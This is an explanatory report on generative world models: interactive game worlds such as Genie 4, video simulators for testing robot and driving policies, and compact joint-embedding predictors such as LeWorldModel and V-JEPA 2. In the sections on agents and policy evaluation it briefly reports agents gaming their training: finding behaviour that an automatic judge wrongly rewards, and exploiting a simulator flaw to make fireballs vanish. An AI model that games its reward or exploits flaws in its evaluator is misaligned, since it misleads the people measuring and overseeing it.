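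A session has no preset length, but the transformer's memory is limited. It generates each frame by attending to the opening picture and description, which stay in its cache throughout, and to a rolling window of recent frames. Older frames drop out of the window along with their actions. If the player builds a hut and walks away, the network's input eventually contains no record of the hut. The description of the original landscape remains, so the model is more likely to restore the empty field than to draw the hut.

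Players can't type instructions fast enough in a fight, so Runway's demonstration assigns prewritten instructions to keys. Pressing W, for instance, might send "The character moves forward." Runway found that pictures are better when someone writes the whole sequence of actions beforehand than in live play. A script can describe what comes into view as the camera turns around, whereas in live play the model has to fill in that view from the opening description and the recent frames.

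Google uses a language model to help with events in Genie 4. Gangwar describes how Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks a complicated prompt into smaller steps, watches the frames as Genie 4 generates them, and revises the remaining steps if the user interrupts. Runway likewise says that making full use of its model can require separate software that tracks the state of the world and writes new actions, such as a shopkeeper's reply to the player. Both arrangements resemble ViMo, the phone simulator that leaves the words on a screen to a language model, because the network that draws the picture doesn't have to work out what should happen next.

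### What a prompt replaces

To add a new place to a game engine, a developer needs 3D models, surface textures, animations, sounds and code that connects them. In Runway's demonstration, a user can instead type "third person perspective dirt bike in a snowy landscape", and a language-model assistant generates the first picture, the description and a set of actions tied to keys. The process takes seconds, and the user can edit all three before playing.

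Some of the scenes in Google's published prompts for Genie 4 would take a lot of work to build in a game engine. One prompt describes a river of pink satin that winds through a meadow and lifts in the wind. Another turns a drawing of a city street into a place the user can explore, in the same drawing style. GameNGen offered nothing like this, and Valevski and colleagues named the difficulty of making new games with it as one of its main limitations, although they thought that new levels or characters made from example pictures might come sooner.

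A prompt only makes an outcome more likely, though. One of the Genie 4 prompts describes a river with exactly two axolotls (a kind of salamander) and ends with "Do not mix animal species or add legs!" A programmer can set the number of axolotls to two, and it will stay at two until the program changes it.

### What an engine guarantees

An engine keeps a record of the game that doesn't depend on what is on screen. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of a locked door. When the player walks away, the door stays locked in the engine's record until something in the game changes it. The engine stores this fact in a single bit, while a pixel-level model has to keep the frames that showed the player turning the key, or a summary of them.

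Small error rates matter a great deal in a long game. Suppose that a generated world reproduces a village correctly 98% of the time when the player returns to it, and that the errors are independent. The chance that all of the first $n$ visits are correct is

$$P(\text{no error in } n \text{ visits}) = 0.98^n$$

which is 82% for 10 visits and 36% for 50. An error can also persist, because the wrong village is now part of the recent past from which the model generates the next frames.

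Saving is harder too. An engine can write its list of values to a file and restore the game exactly a year later. Runway's model can start from a video instead of a single picture, and in one demonstration it continues an eight-second clip with consistent surroundings and sound. A clip could therefore serve as a rough saved game, but it would preserve only what it showed.

A middle course is to generate the scene once and store it as 3D data. Parker-Holder and Fruchter mention two techniques for this, NeRFs and Gaussian splatting, but say Genie 3's worlds are far more dynamic because the model generates each frame in response to the user. A building stored as 3D data stays in place however often the player returns, so the stored version is probably better for a virtual tour of a house. A game with crowds, weather and spreading fire needs a scene that changes, and something has to keep track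 of the changes.

### Measured failures and filmed ones

The controlled tests from 2026 cover smaller research models and give mixed results on how well generated games keep their rules. StatePlay got the rules of *Street Fighter 3* right in about 80% of clips, and ReactiveGWM did so in about 60%. If errors were independent from clip to clip, StatePlay would get through five clips in a row without breaking a rule about a third of the time and ReactiveGWM about 8% of the time, which would be poor reliability for a competitive match.

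Nam and colleagues tested how consistently WorldCam shows a place when the camera returns to it. Retrieving old frames from the same spot reduced the typical pixel difference between two views of it only from about 44 to 39 on the 0–255 scale. By comparison, GameNGen's error is about 9 when it predicts one frame from real ones. Slight differences in camera position probably account for part of WorldCam's error, but a player would probably notice a difference of that size.

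Generated frames get worse as sessions get longer. DreamX-World and two larger open models failed most checks for visible defects after only 30 seconds. Genie 4 may well do much better than these models, but its sessions are up to four times as long.

Evidence about Genie 4 itself is weaker, because it consists mainly of Google's own films. Popular AI notes that Google shortened the sequences and published no benchmark that compares the simulated physics with measured motion. It also collected faults that viewers on the discussion site Hacker News had spotted:

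- A second castle appears in a scene with dragons as the camera moves.
- A castle tower changes from square to round within about ten seconds.
- A motorcyclist who starts without a helmet later has one, although the prompt specifies that he wears none.

Viewers reported these faults, and nobody has counted how often they occur. Still, a company usually chooses its best footage for a launch, so faults that remain in it are probably not rare. A picture-quality score would also miss these changes, because a round tower looks as good as a square one.

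Popular AI proposes a better test. The tester puts an object behind a wall, walks away, comes back and checks whether the same object is still there, then repeats this many times and counts the failures. A model that lost the object 1% of the time would get through 300 runs without a loss only about 5% of the time, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. So 300 clean runs would be good evidence that the model keeps the object at least 99% of the time. Now that Google sells Genie 4 to developers, an outside researcher could run 300 full sessions for about \$3,600.

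### Agents inside generated worlds

An AI agent could practise in the same generated worlds that players explore, with an endless supply of new ones. Google DeepMind has tried this with SIMA, its agent that follows instructions in 3D environments. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that in 2024 SIMA moved through a room generated by Genie 2 and followed commands such as "Open the blue door". In 2025 Parker-Holder and Fruchter put a newer version of SIMA into several Genie 3 worlds and gave it goals in each.

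SIMA received the goal and sent its movements to Genie 3, which received only the movements. A video generator given the goal could show the agent achieving it whatever the agent's movements were. Without the goal, it has to generate what the movements would lead to. It may still show the agent succeeding too often if, for example, doors in its training videos opened more often than they stayed shut. GameNGen has a similar bias when it generates an enemy because the player keeps shooting.

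Parker-Holder and Fruchter published recordings of SIMA acting in Genie 3 worlds but no success rates. They were checking that an agent could operate in these worlds and didn't train SIMA there, so the recordings can't show whether practice in Genie 3 would make an agent better elsewhere.

Runway's test was smaller, but the company reported every attempt. It generated a world with a humanoid robot, a red flag on the left and a blue flag on the right, and let an agent move the robot forwards, backwards, left or right. The agent reached the red flag when told to, then the blue one, then both in the order requested, each on the first try. An agent that walked to flags but ignored their colours would pass all three trials one time in eight. The result is encouraging for such a simple task, but three trials are far too few to give a success rate.

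Training needs many more attempts than this and a way to score them. In an engine, one line of code can compare the robot's position with the flag's. A generated world has no stored positions, so a person or a vision-language model has to judge from the picture whether the robot reached the flag. An agent in training tends to find behaviour that an automatic judge wrongly rewards. A flag that drifts or changes colour during the session would make the scoring less reliable.

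The evidence that skills learned in a generated world can carry over to the real one comes from other work, such as the agent that Ha and Schmidhuber trained in a generated DOOM. They could test it in the real DOOM, but a castle that Genie 4 generates from a prompt has no original in which to test an agent.

A fair test would give one group of agents extra practice in generated worlds and another the same amount in ordinary games, then have both play a game that neither had seen. Google and Runway report no such comparison for the agents in these demonstrations, and Google still lists learning by agents such as SIMA as a future application of Genie 4.

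## Can generated video stand in for reality when robots and cars are trained or tested?

Researchers can run the same robot on a real workbench and inside a generated video of that bench, and count how often it succeeds in each.

A robot's policy is the part of its software that turns observations into actions. Most robot and driving policies take camera images as input, so a simulator that outputs images can test them unchanged. A text world model might correctly predict that a cup falls over, but a policy trained on camera images couldn't use a prediction written as text.

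Testing on real hardware is slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the work that introduced the robot policy OpenVLA, in which 2,500 trials took 100 hours of human work. People also can't put every object back in exactly the same place between trials. Conventional simulators reset perfectly, but someone has to build a 3D model of each object, and cloth and liquids are hard to simulate. A video model can instead start from a photograph of the scene.

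### The loop

A test inside a video model works like this:

1. The policy receives a real picture of the scene and an instruction, such as "put banana in bowl".
2. It outputs a short series of arm movements.
3. The world model takes the picture and the movements, and generates the frames that the robot's cameras would record.
4. The policy receives the generated frames and chooses its next movements, and the cycle repeats until time runs out.
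5. A person or a vision-language model watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

Because the policy reacts to generated frames, one error can cause others. If a banana drifts two centimetres in the video, the policy reaches for the wrong place, and the test may record a failure that the real robot would have avoided.

The movements have to be fed to the network in a form that strongly influences the video it generates. Ma and colleagues compared ways of feeding them to a 1.3-billion-parameter Wan model and scored how closely the generated arm followed the real arm's path, with 1 as a perfect match. The model scored 0.16 without any action input and 0.16 with the action fed in through attention. Drawing the commanded pose as a picture and stacking it on the noisy image latent raised the score to 0.35. The picture shows where on the screen the gripper should be, so the network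 doesn't have to work that out from joint angles.

### Eight policies inside Veo

Google DeepMind ran one of the largest comparisons with real hardware, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025). The team adapted the video generator Veo 2 to take robot movements as input and generate four camera views at once. They tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions had typos or were in Spanish. People judged the generated episodes, which each lasted eight seconds. For comparison, the team ran more than 1,600 real trials, including some in the altered scenes described below.

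The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) explains the two usual measures of agreement. The Pearson correlation is 1 when predicted success rates rise in a straight line with real ones, and 0 when there is no such relationship. The mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, counts only mistakes in the ranking. For $n$ policies with real success rates $R_1, \ldots, R_n$, it is

$$\mathrm{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{the model reverses the order of } i \text{ and } j]$$

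where the last factor is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies succeed 70%, 50% and 45% of the time on the real robot, and 40%, 20% and 25% of the time in the video. The model has swapped the last two, which differ by only five points, so the MMRV is a low 0.03. The correlation is 0.91, although every predicted rate is 20 or 30 points too low.

The Veo simulator behaved much like this example. It ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were lower. A developer could use these predictions to choose the best of several policies, but would also need some real trials to correct the predicted rates before deciding whether the chosen policy drops too many cups to be let into a kitchen.

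Choromanski and colleagues then tested scenes that the policies hadn't trained on. They used an image generator to edit the opening photograph, adding a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy or an unfamiliar object to pick up, and then rebuilt the edited scenes on real tables. For the best policy, the simulator predicted that the toys would reduce performance the least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object the most. These predictions largely matched the real trials, with a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. If that correlation covers just the four kinds of change, unrelated numbers would produce one at least as high about one time in fourteen.

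The videos also showed why the policy failed. When told to pick up a pink brush, the policy went for a banana, which it had seen in training. In another edited scene, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and a human hand lay nearby. In the generated video, the gripper touched the hand, and a real robot did the same when the team rebuilt the scene with props. Developers can look for this kind of danger in generated video without putting anyone at risk.

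The simulator simulates contact poorly, especially with small objects. In one published example, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. These errors may partly explain why the simulator underestimates success.

### Too high or too low

Other video models instead overestimate how well policies perform. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) tested three policies on three tasks in two world models, and the policies did better in both models than on the real robot. The evidence is thin, with only five real runs for each policy and task.

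*ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between success rates in its generated video and real success rates, across three policies and four tasks. Its training data includes failed attempts from a conventional simulator as well as real recordings, because a model that shows grasps succeeding when they would fail in reality overstates a policy's success rate. The model also generates the robot's joint positions, which many policies need along with the images.

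*Physical Canvas* (2026) compares a world model trained with and without extra supervision on the state of the scene. Across four tasks and three policies, the extra supervision raised the model's average correlation with real success from 0.60 to 0.89. The improvement was large for handling test tubes and blocks but minimal for a Rubik's Cube, where the version without it was already close to perfect.

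A high correlation also depends on which policies the researchers test. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator may rank familiar policies correctly but misjudge one that visits new situations or exploits a flaw in the model. Ha and Schmidhuber's agent exploited such a flaw when it learned to make fireballs vanish.

### A missed grasp that succeeds

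Robot recordings mostly show successful demonstrations, so the object nearly always rises when the gripper closes and rises. A model trained on them can learn that the object will rise whether or not the fingers are around it. NeuralOS made the same kind of mistake when it closed windows before the user had clicked.

*DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers shifted the end point of recorded robot movements so that the arm might miss its target, then generated videos for 160 such cases across 54 tasks. No real video of the altered movements existed, so three people looked for visible impossibilities, such as an object that floats up after a missed grasp. The table shows these defects beside the PSNR, which the researchers measured on ordinary recorded movements.

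| Model | PSNR, recorded movements | Object defects, altered movements | Interaction defects, altered movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie Envisioner | 20.7 | 43.8% | 54.4% |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 19.9 | 3.8% | 7.5% |
| DreamTrue, first stage of training | 22.7 | 31.9% | 48.1% |
| DreamTrue, after both stages | 23.1 | 3.1% | 6.3% |

After its first stage of training, DreamTrue had a higher PSNR than any rival but violated physics in almost half of the altered cases. GE-Sim 2.0, whose PSNR was nearly three decibels lower, violated physics in one case out of thirteen. The first-stage DreamTrue also moved the arm along the commanded path more accurately than GE-Sim 2.0, so its mistakes were mostly in how the objects behaved. A developer who chose by PSNR, or by how well the arm followed commands, would have picked the less reliable simulator.

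To fix this, Li and colleagues had people mark defects in generated videos, and released the labels for 44,900 of them. They trained a vision-language model to predict the labels, then used its predictions as a reward for training DreamTrue. DreamTrue generated several videos for each altered movement, and the reward favoured those with fewer predicted defects. This cut interaction defects by seven eighths and barely changed the PSNR.

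A video without visible defects can still show the wrong outcome. If the real gripper would have caught the edge of a cup but the video shows it missing the cup, annotators would not notice the error, because the test only detects outcomes that could never happen.

### Training on failures, and training inside the video

A developer can record more failures instead of correcting the model afterwards. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) does this by letting a robot play. A vision-language model proposes tasks based on what is on the table, and an existing policy tries to carry them out. Some tasks are oddly worded, which makes the policy behave unpredictably, so the robot misses, slips and knocks things over. Limits on each joint prevent violent arm movements, and the robot can run for up to eight hours without supervision.

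Six hours of this play trained a better model than six hours of human demonstrations, and the improvement was mainly on failures. The average LPIPS distance from the real video fell from 0.080 to 0.066 on clips of missed grasps, but only from 0.084 to 0.082 on clips of successful grasps. Training the full model took eight GPUs two days, or about \$1,500 at \$4 per GPU-hour.

Yin and colleagues then used the model to improve a policy by reinforcement learning in generated video, and its success rate on the real robot rose by up to 65%. Unlike the demonstrations of agents in Genie 3 and GWM Worlds 2, this result includes a test of the trained policy outside the model. The 65% figure is a best case and comes from one laboratory's robot set-up.

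In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) create examples of failure without running the robot. They alter the movements in successful recordings by opening the gripper at the wrong moment or shifting the arm, and reward the model when the generated video follows the altered movements and looks physically possible. They also train on videos of human hands, which are far easier to collect than robot recordings. The method draws both hands and grippers as simple skeletons to make them comparable.

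### Which picture scores predict a useful simulator?

Ma and colleagues had people grade generated robot episodes from a public competition with more than 100 teams. The episodes contained 324,000 generated segments in total, with 20 to 30 in each episode. A grade of 2 or 3 meant that the video reached the same outcome as the real trial, and 0 or 1 meant that it didn't. The researchers then checked which automatic scores rose with the grades.

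| Automatic score | Correlation with the human grade |
|---|---|
| Objects keep their appearance | 0.88 |
| Perspective, lighting and overlap look right | 0.86 |
| The video follows the instruction | 0.84 |
| Contact and forces look right, according to a vision-language model | −0.11 |
| Textures stay stable | −0.42 |
| Background stays stable | −0.45 |

Picture-quality measures as a group correlated at 0.78 with the human grade, partly because the grade itself includes picture quality. An episode with the correct outcome gets 3 if it looks good and 2 if it doesn't, and one with the wrong outcome gets 1 or 0 on the same basis. This overlap may partly explain why the correlation seems to contradict the DreamTrue result.

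The negative correlations are easier to interpret, because a video in which nothing moves has a perfectly stable background but follows none of the commands. The general vision-language model was also poor at judging physics. Ma and colleagues trained another one on the human grades, and its grades exactly matched people's for 88% of more than 5,000 videos. It scored 0.73 on a measure that discounts chance agreement, where 1 is perfect.

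### Six encoders, one robot model

*Reconstruction or Semantics?* tests whether better pictures make a better robot simulator by comparing six encoders in an otherwise unchanged model. Three of them learned to reconstruct images: the Stable Diffusion 3 autoencoder, VA-VAE and Cosmos. The other three, V-JEPA 2.1, Web-DINO and SigLIP 2, learned to capture what an image or video contains, as did the DINOv3 encoder in MIRA.

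The researchers trained small and large versions of the same transformer with every encoder, keeping the training recipe and the 256 tokens per frame fixed. They trained on BridgeV2, a collection of about 60,000 demonstrations by one type of robot arm, at 256 × 256 pixels. Each model received two past frames and generated the next ones in order, with ten denoising steps per frame. They assessed the models on planning and policy success, picture quality, and how much information the latents contain about actions and success.

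The planning test uses a real change between two moments. In each of five rounds, a search tries 400 possible actions, keeps the 50 whose predicted latents are closest to the real latent, and draws new candidates around them. The error is the distance between the search's final action and the one the robot took. The search starts at the correct action, so the test measures how far the model's predictions move it away, not whether it could find that action unaided.

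For policy success, OpenVLA attempted 20 tasks eight times each inside every world model. An attempt counted as a success only if two vision-language models both judged it successful. In the table, lower planning error and FVD are better. These FVD values use a different network from the usual one, so they aren't comparable with MIRA's.

| Encoder | Policy success, small model | Policy success, large model | FVD, large model | Planning error, large model |
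|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 16.9% | 35.0% | 3.5 | 0.120 |
| VA-VAE | 17.5% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Cosmos | 24.4% | 40.6% | 6.5 | 0.132 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 34.4% | 35.0% | 5.4 | 0.093 |
| Web-DINO | 21.2% | 32.5% | 6.0 | 0.087 |
| SigLIP 2 | 32.5% | 35.6% | 6.7 | 0.088 |

Among the large models, the one with the Stable Diffusion encoder made the most realistic video, but its planning error was about a third higher than that of the three content encoders. Its video became more realistic with size, as its FVD fell from 6.8 to 3.5, but its planning error didn't improve (0.111 for the small version and 0.120 for the large one).

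Picture quality didn't reliably predict policy success either. The small models with Stable Diffusion and SigLIP 2 encoders had almost the same FVD, 6.8 and 6.9, but OpenVLA succeeded about twice as often with SigLIP 2. SigLIP 2 did have the better FID, which compares single frames, at 7.9 against 17.4. Among the large models in the table, however, Cosmos had the worst FID and the highest policy success. Each success rate is uncertain by about four points, so the large models are too close to rank on policy success. The content encoders therefore had an advantage only among the small models, where their success rates were 9.8 points higher on average.

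On the third axis, the content encoders led at both model sizes. The researchers trained a network to infer the robot's action from successive latents. On real frames, its predictions correlated with the true actions at 0.83 for V-JEPA 2.1 and 0.51 for Stable Diffusion. Another network predicted from the latents whether an attempt had succeeded. On video from the large models, its accuracy was 80% with V-JEPA 2.1 and 69% with Stable Diffusion.

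Models with picture-rebuilding encoders tended to get objects wrong, such as by adding a white basket or a green towel that should not have been there, while those with content encoders got the geometry wrong and showed a drawer less open than it should have been. Content encoders need hardly any extra computing because the transformer handles the same number of tokens.

The policy results have a weakness that the other two axes don't share, because nobody ran OpenVLA on a real robot for this comparison. A success rate of 40% may therefore be no more accurate than one of 17%, and a world model that shows missed grasps as successes would score well. The judging was also unreliable. When the policy poured almonds into a pot in one SigLIP 2 model, one judge passed all eight attempts and the other passed two.

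Scardecchia and Yang ran three policies on 17 BridgeV2 tasks inside five world models and compared the results with published success rates from real robots. With ten denoising steps, the world model whose autoencoder had learned to predict the next latent agreed best with the real rates. This supports the view that the organisation of the latents matters for testing policies as well as for how the video looks.

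### Waymo's simulated roads

Waymo's robotaxis use cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, so a simulator has to generate both kinds of data to test the driving software unchanged. The Waymo World Model, which Waymo (2026) announced in February, generates both. Waymo built it on Genie 3 and trained it further to produce lidar data in the format of its own sensors.

Engineers can control a simulation in three ways. They can change how the car drives, for example to test whether it could safely have gone ahead where it yielded. They can move the other road users, the lanes and the traffic signals. They can also type a description to turn a sunny street snowy or put an elephant in the road. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation. Methods that rebuild a recorded drive in 3D break down when the new route strays too far from the recorded one,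 because the cameras didn't record what lies there. A generative model can fill in the missing parts, but the result is a guess.

Waymo has published short videos, some interactive 3D views and a description of the controls. It mentions a more efficient version for long scenes, but not how much computing it saves. The Decoder noted in *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations. Waymo doesn't report how often a generated car or pedestrian behaves impossibly, or whether the driving software makes the same decisions in generated scenes as on real roads. It says its software drives billions of virtual miles, but not how many of them are in this model.

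Waymo could make such a comparison for ordinary traffic, since its cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. It has almost nothing to compare with for rare encounters, such as tornadoes and elephants, which are the main reason to use a generative model. In the comparison of Vista and Epona, the model with the better-looking video followed steering commands less well, which is a warning against judging a model by how its video looks.

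One way to limit the guessing is to have the network generate only the sensor data. OmniDreams does this inside AlpaSim, a driving simulator whose ordinary software handles the traffic and physics. The simulator stores the positions of other cars, so the network only has to draw the cars.

Waymo's cars have had problems on real roads despite the company's use of simulation. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a column on a Chinese technology site, describes two recalls. In May, Waymo recalled about 3,800 robotaxis because some could fail to avoid flooded roads, and in June it recalled 3,871 that might drive into closed construction zones on fast roads. The February announcement had included a simulated flooded street. DoNews cautions against blaming the world model, since failing to recognise a barrier is a different fault from recognising it but giving priority to another hazard. A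 generated construction zone could expose either fault, but only if its cones, barriers and traffic speeds match those on the real road.

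## What is gained and lost by predicting compact representations instead?

Robot and driving simulators have to output images because the software they test takes images as input. A planner can choose actions by comparing predicted representations without turning them into images. To decide whether to push a block left or right, for example, it only has to work out which push brings the block closer to its target.

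### The argument against predicting pixels

Yann LeCun made the best-known case for predicting compact representations. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) proposed machines that use a world model to plan their actions. In lecture slides a month later, LeCun (2022) contrasted two designs. A generative model predicts the next picture, while a joint-embedding model predicts an encoder's output for that picture. The encoder can drop details, which the model then never has to predict.

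The argument for dropping details is that many of them are unpredictable and many don't affect the choice of action. *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?* (Majumdar, 2026) gives examples such as the motion of leaves in the background and the face of the next person to walk through an office door. A pixel-level model has to generate something for each of these, and training penalises it for wrong predictions.

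But an unpredictable detail can still matter, like the red "Not delivered" on the phone. Training an encoder only to make prediction easy pushes it to drop this warning. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), lecture notes on LeCun's proposal, adds that the task determines which information is redundant. A robot that prunes hedges, for example, needs information about the leaves.

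### How joint-embedding prediction works

Researchers call these models joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs ("embedding" is another word for a representation). Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, present a simple one with 15 million parameters, which trains on a single GPU in a few hours. Each training step works like this:

1. The encoder, a small transformer, turns a frame of 224 × 224 pixels into a list of 192 numbers. The frame has 150,528 colour values, so the list is 784 times shorter.
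2. The predictor takes the lists for up to three recent frames, along with the actions, and outputs a list for the next frame.
3. The encoder also processes the real next frame, and training reduces the squared distance between the predicted list and the real one.

In symbols, with $o$ for a frame and $a$ for an action,

$$z_t = \text{enc}(o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \text{pred}(z_t, a_t), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

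This loss can fall to zero without the model learning anything useful. If the encoder outputs the same list for every frame, the predictor only has to output that list too. Researchers call this collapse. A pixel-level model can't collapse in this way because its target is the real frame, which training can't change.

LeWorldModel prevents collapse with a second term, which pushes the lists in each batch of training examples to follow a bell curve:

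$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} T\big(h^{(m)}\big)$$

It is hard to test directly whether lists of 192 numbers follow a bell curve in all dimensions at once. Training therefore projects every list onto $M = 1{,}024$ random directions, which gives one number per list for each direction. The numbers for direction $m$ make up $h^{(m)}$, and the statistic $T$ measures how far they are from a standard bell curve. If the projections match a bell curve in every possible direction, a theorem guarantees that the lists as a whole do too.

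The statistic compares the average of $e^{ith}$ over the projections $h$ in a batch with its value for a bell curve, $e^{-t^2/2}$, at a range of values of $t$. If the encoder has collapsed and every projection is zero, the average is 1 for every $t$, while the bell curve gives 0.61 at $t = 1$ and 0.14 at $t = 2$. This mismatch produces a large penalty, which drives training away from collapse.

Earlier models used other remedies. DINO-WM uses a pretrained image encoder, DINOv2, without training it further. PLDM trains its own encoder but needs seven loss terms, with six weights to tune. Testing every combination of ten values per weight would take a million training runs; Maes and colleagues tried 256 combinations. In LeWorldModel, only the weight $\lambda$ needs tuning.

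Most of these models also output a single prediction. *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a trade-off in which the model cannot represent several possible futures but needs less computation. A single prediction can be a blend of several outcomes that matches no real screen. LeCun's slides allow for an extra input that selects one of the possible outcomes, but LeWorldModel has no such input.

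### Planning by search

A world model predicts what actions will do, but something else has to choose among them. The usual tool is the cross-entropy method, the type of search that the researchers used to compare six encoders for robot models. In one test task, Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. LeWorldModel receives a picture of the block in its final place and plans as follows:

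1. The encoder turns the current frame and the goal picture into lists of numbers.
2. The program draws 300 random plans. Each has five steps, and each step bundles five actions.
3. The predictor rolls out all 300 plans.
4. The program scores each plan by the squared distance between its last predicted list and the goal's list.
5. It keeps the 30 best plans, computes their average and spread, and draws 300 new plans from a bell curve with that average and spread.
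6. After up to 30 rounds, the agent carries out the average plan, and the program plans again from a new picture.

The number of predictions is the number of plans $n$ times the steps in each plan $H$ times the rounds $J$. If one prediction takes time $c$, the search takes about

$$n \times H \times J \times c$$

On Push-T, this comes to 300 × 5 × 30 = 45,000 predictions for 25 actions. The other tasks use ten rounds instead of 30, or 15,000 predictions. Even FastFrames, at 36 ms for each set of four frames, would need 27 minutes to make 45,000 predictions one after another.

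The table applies the formula to published searches. The last column is the total time divided by the number of predictions. This is an average because a GPU rolls out many plans at once.

| Model | Plans × steps × rounds | Predictions | Time | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos (video diffusion) | 80 × 1 × 10 | 800 | 4 min | 300 ms |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | 800 × 1 × 10 | 8,000 | 16 s | 2 ms |
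| Navigation model, 784 tokens per frame | 80 × 8 × 1, repeated 3 times | 1,920 | 177 s | 92 ms |
| Navigation model, 16 tokens per frame | 80 × 8 × 1, repeated 3 times | 1,920 | 1.3 s | 0.7 ms |
| LeWorldModel | 300 × 5 × 10 to 30 | 15,000 to 45,000 | Under 1 s | Under 0.07 ms |

The models differ in size, image resolution and hardware, so the only fair comparisons are between Cosmos and V-JEPA 2-AC and between the two navigation models. The times for the navigation models cover only the rollouts.

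### One token per frame

LeWorldModel encodes each frame as a single token, while DINO-WM uses about 200. Maes and colleagues found that LeWorldModel planned up to 48 times faster and finished a complete plan in under a second.

LeWorldModel was faster and often performed better too. It reached more goals than DINO-WM and PLDM on Push-T and on a task with a two-jointed arm, though DINO-WM did slightly better at moving a cube in three dimensions. Both other models beat LeWorldModel on the simplest task, Two-Room, in which a dot moves from one room to another through a door. Maes and colleagues suggest that this task doesn't vary enough for its representations to follow a bell curve in 192 dimensions. When LeWorldModel and DINO-WM were given the same amount of computation, which limited DINO-WM to far fewer plans, LeWorldModel did clearly better on both Push-T and the cube.

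### A robot arm with 16 seconds to think

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) compares the two kinds of prediction on a real robot. Its billion-parameter encoder learned from unlabeled video. The researchers froze the encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on about 62 hours of robot-arm recordings to make V-JEPA 2-AC. They compared it with Cosmos, Nvidia's seven-billion-parameter video model, which they trained further on recordings from the same collection.

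Both models planned one movement at a time on the same type of GPU, and each compared its prediction with the goal picture in its own latent space. The table gives success rates over ten trials in a laboratory that did not appear in the robot recordings.

| Task | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 0% | 80% |
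| Pick up a box and place it | 0% | 50% |

Picking up and placing an object takes 18 movements. At four minutes each, Cosmos needs 72 minutes, while V-JEPA 2-AC needs about five.

Some of the difference in success may come from the search rather than the predictions, because the search with V-JEPA 2-AC tried ten times as many actions per round. Trying as many with Cosmos would have taken 40 minutes per movement. The team that built V-JEPA 2-AC also adapted Cosmos for the test and knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it, so a specialist might get better results from it. But Cosmos failed all 30 of its attempts at grasping a cup or at picking up and placing an object, so a better search would have to improve its results a lot to close the gap.

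V-JEPA 2-AC's representation isn't compact. It describes each 256 × 256 frame with 256 tokens of 1,408 numbers each, or 360,448 in total, nearly twice the frame's 196,608 colour values. The speed comes from a smaller network that makes each prediction in one pass, without repeated denoising.

V-JEPA 2-AC has to infer from the camera picture which way "left" and "forward" are, and it makes mistakes when the picture doesn't show the robot's base. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked. In one test that varied a single movement, the movement the model scored as best pointed in the right direction but covered only about half the correct distance. Such an error is less serious for a robot that takes a new picture after every movement.

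### CompACT: a picture in 128 bits

A developer can also keep the usual planning method and shrink the description of each frame. *Planning in 8 Tokens* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that plans routes for wheeled robots. The robot has a picture of its destination, and the planner searches for the path whose predicted last frame looks most like that picture.

The baseline uses the Stable Diffusion autoencoder, which turns each 224 × 224 frame into 784 tokens. Planning a two-second route with it took 178.78 seconds. Kim and colleagues' encoder, CompACT, uses 16 or eight tokens per frame. Each token is one of about 65,000 codes and takes 16 bits, so an eight-token frame takes 128 bits. CompACT starts from the frozen image network DINOv3, which discards much of the texture and lighting. A small trained network then condenses DINOv3's output into the tokens.

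The supplement to *Planning in 8 Tokens* breaks down the planning time in a separate timing. The baseline spent 177.05 of 177.70 seconds rolling out frames and only 0.65 seconds turning the results into pictures, so nearly all the time went into predicting enough detail to draw them. With 16 tokens, the rollouts took 1.34 seconds, a 132-fold speedup from a 49-fold reduction in tokens. CompACT's world model also fills in its 16 codes in eight passes, while a conventional diffusion model can need hundreds of denoising steps.

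The table gives the full planning time and the average distance between the planned path and the real one for two collections of recorded drives. Lower is better for both measures.

| Tokens per frame | Planning time | Path error, RECON | Path error, SCAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 (baseline) | 178.78 s | 1.262 | 1.065 |
| 16 | 5.78 s | 1.330 | 1.358 |
| 8 | 4.83 s | 1.373 | 1.391 |

Compression made the path error 5% to 9% worse on RECON and 28% to 31% worse on SCAND, a large loss for a method that Kim and colleagues call competitive. The baseline they trained was also smaller than the original navigation model, whose published error on RECON was 1.13. Even so, three minutes is too long for a robot to spend planning two seconds of driving, and the compressed model's five seconds is much closer to practical.

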